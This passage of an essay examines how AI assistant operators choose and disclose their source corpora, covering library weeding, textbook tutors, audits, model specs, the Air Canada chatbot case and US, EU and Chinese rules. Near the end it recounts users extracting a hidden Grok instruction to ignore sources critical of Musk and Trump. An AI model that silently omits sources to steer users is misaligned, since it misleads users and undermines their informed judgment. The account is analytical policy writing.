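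Libraries also remove books routinely. Many American librarians do this with the CREW method, which the Texas state library publishes. It uses the acronym MUSTIE for books that are misleading, ugly (worn out), superseded, trivial, irrelevant to the community or easily available elsewhere. Each subject has a formula. Under 8/3/MUSTIE, for example, a librarian would consider discarding a book if it is more than eight years old, if nobody has used it for three years, or if it has one of the MUSTIE faults.

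Librarians are meant to use the formula only to choose which books to look at. In 2023 students in Peel, a school district near Toronto, returned to half-empty library shelves after a weeding exercise meant to make the collection more inclusive. Some schools had apparently removed every book published in 2008 or earlier. The district denied that books were supposed to be removed for their age alone, but Ontario's education minister ordered it to stop. An operator that deletes documents by date without looking at them could make the same mistake, and its users would not see the gaps.

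### Tutors built on textbooks

An AI tutor restricted to a set textbook would reflect the choices of whoever approved the book. The governments that have built AI into their teaching materials have so far mostly avoided subjects where those choices would cause a dispute. In March 2025, South Korea introduced AI textbooks for mathematics, English and computing that adapted exercises to each pupil. Parliament reduced them to optional supplementary material that August, after teachers and parents complained.

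NCERT is closer to the disputed material. It is adding AI features to DIKSHA, its national learning platform, including reading aloud in several Indian languages, searching for specific moments in videos, and adaptive lessons. Lalitha (2026) reports in *NCERT to launch audio textbooks* that the adaptive lessons are for mathematics in Classes 9 and 10. The deletions of material about the Mughals and Gandhi therefore can't affect them. But an audio version of the shortened Class 12 books would leave out the same material.

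Nobody seems to have published a test of a history tutor restricted to a disputed textbook, so we can only infer its effect. Suppose a Texas school had a tutor that used only the edition Goldstein read. A pupil asks why families moved to the suburbs in the 1950s, and the tutor answers that some wanted to escape congestion or crime. The answer is faithful to the book and leaves out housing discrimination. If the pupil then asks whether Black families could buy those houses, the tutor has to admit that its book doesn't cover this or answer from its training. Admitting the omission would at least reveal it, but the pupil has to know enough to ask.

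Teachers currently fill some of these gaps. Those Goldstein interviewed knew their textbooks were imperfect and liked to add speeches and letters from the period. The tutor could not do the same if it were instructed to answer only from the textbook.

### What operators could borrow

Texas approves its rubric about two years before reviewers apply it to social studies books. An operator could also publish its criteria before it sees the documents, though it wouldn't need two years. Doing so would make it harder to adjust the criteria to suit a favoured publisher. Texas also requires the regional centres that help with reviews to report any ties to the publishers, and posts these reports online. The same rule would suit an operator that licenses a publisher's articles and also decides how high to rank them.

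Hearings are too slow for individual documents in a corpus of thousands, but would be feasible for general rules, such as whose medical guidelines count as official. A challenge procedure like the one libraries use could cover individual documents, with two changes. Leaving a challenged document in place makes sense if it contains a disputed opinion, but if the challenge is about a wrong drug dose, the operator should suspend the document while somebody checks it. The procedure should also let people request missing documents. Library challenges are mostly about removal, which wouldn't help the Canadian doctors who couldn't find their own guidelines in OpenEvidence.

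Any such procedure would attract organised campaigns. The Washington Post found in 2023 that 11 people had filed about 60% of the more than 1,000 school book challenges it analysed. The American Library Association attributed 72% of the attempts to censor library books in 2024 to pressure groups, officials and school administrators, and 16% to parents. Campaigners can now have a language model write their complaints, so the number of complaints would soon reflect campaign activity. An operator would do better to judge each objection once, however many people send it. Organised critics are sometimes right. Mel and Norma Gabler, a conservative couple who scrutinised Texas textbooks for four decades, found many factual errors that publishers had to correct.

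The Texas board shows that elections don't prevent capture, since a majority can overrule the board's own experts. But voters could replace that majority, and users have no such power over an operator. The long delay will keep the old standards in high schools until 2033, but it also gives the new board time to revise the new standards before they reach classrooms.

In *The Language Police* (2003), the historian Diane Ravitch described how publishers and test developers protected themselves by removing material that either the left or the right might dislike. Reviewers for a proposed national reading test rejected a true story about a blind man who climbed a mountain, partly because it suggested that blindness made climbing harder. An operator under pressure from both sides could likewise drop every document that draws complaints. On puberty blockers, that would mean dropping both WPATH's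 standards and the Cass Review. A parent who asked about blockers for a 14-year-old would then get a few sentences about seeing a doctor and wouldn't learn that doctors disagree.

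## What should operators disclose, and who can hold them to it?

A procedure for challenging documents is little use to people who can't find out which documents an assistant draws on. Klonick and DiResta complain that AI systems have no ingredient label. Operators could provide something like one, and most of the remedies critics propose are versions of it.

### A published policy, a source list and a change log

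A selection policy states which documents an operator includes, who decides, and what gets a document removed. An operator that chooses its sources deliberately has already made these decisions, so writing them down takes little work. GDS comes closest to having such a policy, but readers have to piece it together from a transparency record and the developers' documentation. The record's entry for completeness is "N/A", which shows that an operator can fill in a disclosure form without disclosing much.

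A policy also doesn't specify every source. A corpus of "leading medical journals and guidelines" might or might not include the Canadian Cardiovascular Society's guidelines, and a doctor in Toronto would need the actual list to find out. Magisterium AI lets users browse its library. OpenEvidence announces its licences but publishes no full list.

For an assistant that searches the open web, a monthly count of how often it cited each site would be more informative than a list of every page it can reach, which would be too long to be useful. The operator can compute these counts from its own logs and publish them without revealing how it ranks pages. If OpenAI had published such counts, nobody would have needed outside firms' estimates to learn that Reddit had nearly vanished from ChatGPT's citations.

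To explain why Reddit vanished, the operator would have to keep a dated log of changes to its sources and retrieval software, because the counts wouldn't show the cause. In a closed collection, the log should give a reason for each removal, since a deleted document otherwise leaves no trace. If a title would expose someone's personal data, the operator could publish only the number of removals and the reason.

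Operators can object that publishing all this helps people manipulate the assistant. Klonick and DiResta note that brands and creators already work to get their content retrieved, and a company that knew which forums counted most would post there. This is a good reason to keep ranking weights private but a weaker one to hide the names of sources, because citations already expose many of them and analytics firms sell citation totals. Hiding the names mostly keeps them from ordinary users, who don't buy analytics reports. The risk is smaller still in a closed corpus, since knowing that an assistant uses the *New England Journal of Medicine* doesn't help anyone get a bad paper into it.

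Operators should tell users which publishers they license from, which years each licence covers, and whether it is for training, retrieval or both. They should also say whether a publisher's payment depends on how often the assistant cites it, since that could affect how the assistant ranks sources. Some object that licences are confidential, but publishers and operators often announce their deals, and users don't need to know the price. A small operator may have trouble getting a large publisher to let it disclose this.

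### Labels and attribution

Few users will read a source list, so some information has to appear in the answer. One proposal is to label answers that rest on a single contested authority. Software can check whether an answer rests on a single authority by counting the publishers behind the retrieved passages. Deciding whether that authority is contested is harder, because almost every authority has critics. If objections from a few websites were enough to trigger a warning on every answer about vaccines, the label would create the false balance that due weight is meant to prevent.

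An operator could apply the label only when another organisation it already treats as authoritative disagrees. An answer based on the CDC's changed page would then carry a label if the American Academy of Pediatrics was also in the corpus. But an assistant with only WPATH's standards in its corpus would never label its answers about puberty blockers, even though its users would need the warning most.

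People may also ignore labels. Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* in 2022 that showing NewsGuard's ratings next to links in a browser did not measurably improve the average participant's news diet or reduce false beliefs, though it helped the heaviest readers of unreliable sites. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people who saw a Google AI summary clicked one of its source links in about 1% of visits. Neither study tested labels on chatbot answers that flag a contested authority, but both suggest operators shouldn't expect much from them.

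Attribution within the sentence is harder to miss. Someone who reads "the UK's chief medical officers advise no more than 14 units a week" learns whose advice it is without clicking on anything. The system has to track which passage supports which claim, which Hagen and colleagues list among the open research questions. Attribution also makes answers longer and can make settled facts sound like opinions, as in "According to the NHS, smoking causes cancer". Operators would do best to attribute recommendations and disputed judgments and state the rest plainly. Of the major remedies, attribution is the closest to what assistants already do, but it can only cover views that the retriever finds.

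One working group at Hagen and colleagues' seminar proposed a bigger change, "generation-augmented retrieval", in which a language model helps people find and engage with sources instead of mainly writing an answer from them. This would give readers back some of the choice they had with a list of search results. It would also take more of their time, and people use assistants largely to save time.

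### Letting users choose the corpus

Some products already let users choose sources. Perplexity has offered searches limited to academic papers or to online discussions, and Google's NotebookLM answers from documents the user selects. An operator could go further and offer named collections, such as British official health advice or Catholic teaching. Users would then know whose documents the assistant was using, but the operator would have to maintain and test each collection separately.

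People may choose sources they already agree with, and the *Generative Echo Chamber?* experiment suggests that they may not notice the resulting slant. But people have long chosen their own newspapers, and a hidden default can be slanted too. An operator could reduce this risk by adding a note to its answer when another collection gives a different one. For example, someone who had chosen British advice on alcohol would learn that Canada's low-risk limit is about a quarter of the UK's.

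Many people never change a default setting, so an operator that lets users choose their sources is still responsible for the default collection, which most people will use.

### An appeal route

Publishers have reason to complain both when an assistant leaves them out and when it misreports them. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers that four assistants gave to questions about the news. They found that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions. Large broadcasters can document such errors and get a company's attention, but the society that publishes a small country's medical guidelines probably can't.

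Most assistants have a feedback button, but pressing it rarely produces a decision with reasons. An appeals process would need a deadline and a written reply that refers to the published policy. If a website is missing from the assistant's sources, the operator should at least explain whether it blocked the site, its crawler couldn't read it, or its retriever ranked it too low. With that information, the publisher can contest a block or try to fix a crawling problem, which may take only an afternoon.

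Misreporting is harder to correct, because the operator would have to repeat the question in many wordings to check whether the error was gone. Spammers who wanted a better ranking would also appeal, so the operator would need a quick way to reject hopeless appeals.

### Why outsiders struggle to audit an assistant

All of these remedies depend on operators telling the truth. Outside auditors could check whether they do, but two papers from 2026 describe how difficult that is now.

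Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search switched on. They asked each one three times in ChatGPT and three times through the API, the interface that lets software query a model directly. Most evaluations use the API because a program can send it thousands of questions. Every session was new, with no memory or personal data. To compare the sources cited in two answers, the researchers used the Jaccard overlap:

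$$J=\frac{\text{webpages cited in both answers}}{\text{webpages cited in at least one of them}}$$

| Answers compared | Overlap in webpages | Overlap in websites |
|---|---|---|
| Both from ChatGPT, or both from the API | 17–18% | 39% |
| One from ChatGPT, one from the API | 10.9% | 29.8% |

The answers cited between four and five webpages on average. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared just over one webpage, and a ChatGPT answer and an API answer shared about one. An auditor who uses the API studies a somewhat different selection of sources from the one ChatGPT's users see.

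Using ChatGPT itself solves that problem but still requires many repetitions. Suppose a page normally appears in 30% of the answers to a question, which is roughly what these overlaps imply for a typical page. The chance that it is missing from *n* answers in a row is 0.7<sup>n</sup>, which first falls below 5% at nine answers. An auditor with 100 questions would need 900 conversations to look for missing sources this way, and some pages would still be missing by chance. With a change log, the auditor could look up the removals and test only those.

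The medical content varied much less than the sources. The clinical concepts that GPT-5.4 added, such as possible diagnoses and tests, overlapped by about 0.62 within one interface and 0.59 between the two. Perhaps the different webpages mostly agreed, or perhaps the model relied on its training and cited whatever pages supported its answer. These were everyday questions from patients, but on a subject like gender dysphoria, different pages could well change the advice.

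In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether health chatbots respond differently to different people. They created simulated users who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, but mainly documented the obstacles. Single factual questions produced stable answers, which hid the chatbots' tendency to agree with users over longer conversations. The researchers couldn't tell whether location, cookies or earlier chats affected an answer, and they couldn't always reset a session to a clean state. Terms of service and bot detection restricted large tests, and breaking the terms can lead to a closed account or a lawsuit. Accuracy scores didn't measure tone or omissions. A language model could have judged these, but it might share the biases of the model it was judging.

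The models also changed without version numbers that outsiders could trace. Pu and colleagues had a related problem after collecting their main data in April 2026. When they returned in August to test ChatGPT's new health feature, GPT-5.4 was no longer available in ChatGPT.

Gorijavolu and colleagues report no counts of prompts or answers, so their paper can't show how much responses vary between users. But their account of the obstacles explains why companies do much of the testing themselves. OpenAI, for example, designed HealthBench, a test of health conversations, and ran it on its own models.

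They ask developers to disclose which kinds of user information can affect health answers, to publish version numbers and change logs, and to let approved researchers run large tests without fear of being sued. They also want continuous monitoring after release, as regulators can require for medical devices. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require companies to provide an API that reproduces what consumers get.

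These proposals would make audits much easier, but they don't fully cover the corpus. The change logs proposed in *Testing the Black Box* would cover changes to the model, its safety measures and its personalisation, so a company could comply without disclosing that it had stopped retrieving a major source. An auditor of sources also needs to see the passages that the system retrieved but didn't cite, and to rerun a question with a document added or removed. Operators could offer this access on a frozen copy of the system, under a confidentiality agreement that still allowed the auditor to publish the findings. This would take staff time and computing, and publishers would have to permit it in their licences.

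### What developers' own rules require

The large developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) tells models to base factual answers on "reliable sources" and to give each significant view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This is close to Wikipedia's rule of due weight, but it doesn't define a reliable source or come with a public list of sources and ratings. OpenAI also treats selectively omitting viewpoints as a way of steering users, and it forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own.

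Operators could override the default of objectivity. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies. OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. Developers' instructions were private by default, and the model was supposed to avoid confirming or denying that confidential ones existed. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users more protection than people using other companies' assistants built on the same model. In ChatGPT, outside customisation was not allowed to introduce biases or omissions that could keep users from forming informed opinions.

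OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and reorganised it around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Objectivity remains a default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally unchanged. An operator can therefore still give its assistant a slant.

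Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully follow the new rules and has asked the public where people disagree with those rules. Critics can compare a model's answers with the published rules, but they can't check all of OpenAI's promises this way because some concern what the company intends in training, as it explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

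Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has similar defaults. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and be sceptical of low-quality websites. Operators can adjust its even-handedness within limits. Anthropic doesn't list the websites it considers low-quality.

A private instruction can exclude sources from an assistant's answers. In February 2025, users got xAI's chatbot Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore all sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, said an employee had made the change without approval, and xAI removed it. A model that followed OpenAI's rule on confidential instructions would have refused to reveal the instruction, and users would not have found it. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions that May, after another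 unauthorised change, which shows that disclosure is commercially viable.

### An airline pays for its chatbot's mistake

Companies write these rules for themselves, but a court can make them pay for a wrong answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate Jake Moffatt, who had used the chatbot on its website in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which correctly stated that the discount wasn't available after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

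Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

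The tribunal learned little about how the chatbot worked, so the case doesn't show whether the error came from the documents or the software. The tribunal held Air Canada liable regardless, even though the chatbot had linked to the correct page. An operator can't count on a court to expect users to check the sources.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it would help few people who receive a slanted answer. Moffatt could point to a false statement and a loss in dollars, but someone whose assistant left out Canada's alcohol guidance has received no false statement and would struggle to prove a loss. Liability like this gives operators a reason to remove errors and outdated pages, but it doesn't reveal how they choose their sources or set a standard for which ones to choose.

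### "Unbiased" AI for the US government

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when people seek facts, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

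The exception for judgments that users can see encourages disclosure. The order also lets vendors show compliance by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. Guidance issued by the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 requires agencies to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. These documents go to the agency buying the model, and the public may never see them.

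The order also imposes a view of what neutrality means. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and defines DEI to include concepts such as unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism". A company selling a medical assistant to a federal hospital might leave out WPATH's standards for fear of losing the contract, even though the order doesn't mention them.

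The principles apply to the models that agencies buy, but it's not clear that they apply to the pages an agency chooses to load into one. If a model accurately repeats the CDC's changed page on autism to a parent, its developer can argue that the model added no judgment.

### EU law and retrieval sources

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers list their main datasets and the web domains from which they collected the most content, generally the top 10%, though smaller companies can list fewer. The Commission's explanatory notice excludes material that a model uses only while operating, such as in retrieval-augmented generation, unless the model also learns from it. The summary can therefore list thousands of websites without showing which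 ones the assistant currently looks up.

Other parts of the Act don't fill this gap. Its data-quality rules for high-risk systems cover the data used for training, validation and testing. Its transparency rules require operators to tell people they are talking to an AI, but not where its answers come from.

The Digital Services Act (2022) may reach further. Once the Commission designates a search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, its operator must assess the risks it poses to public debate and public health, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. Google Search, which shows AI summaries, is designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold. An auditor under this law could ask why a source had disappeared from the answers. Both European laws mostly require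 companies to reveal their choices without dictating them, although a company that has to reduce risks to public health will find some sources harder to defend than others.

### China's rules on sources and answers

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content such as that which undermines national unity or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A technical document from 2024 gives detailed rules for training data. Before collecting text from a source, a developer must assess a sample of it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Developers must also test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A national standard based on this document took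 effect in November 2025.

The 5% rule applies to training text, so it has the same gap as the EU's summary. The gap matters less in practice because the Interim Measures apply to the answer wherever its content came from. An operator that retrieves a forbidden article and summarises it breaks the rules, and the safest way to avoid this is to keep such articles out of the corpus. China also restricts which outlets' news other websites may republish. The regulator's 2021 list of 1,358 approved sources omitted Caixin, a business publication known for its investigations. An operator unsure whether a chatbot's summary counts as republishing has good reason to use only approved sources.

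Users don't see the choice of content that these rules impose. The Interim Measures require a company to explain the sources, size and types of its training data to regulators who inspect it, but not to the people who use its chatbot.
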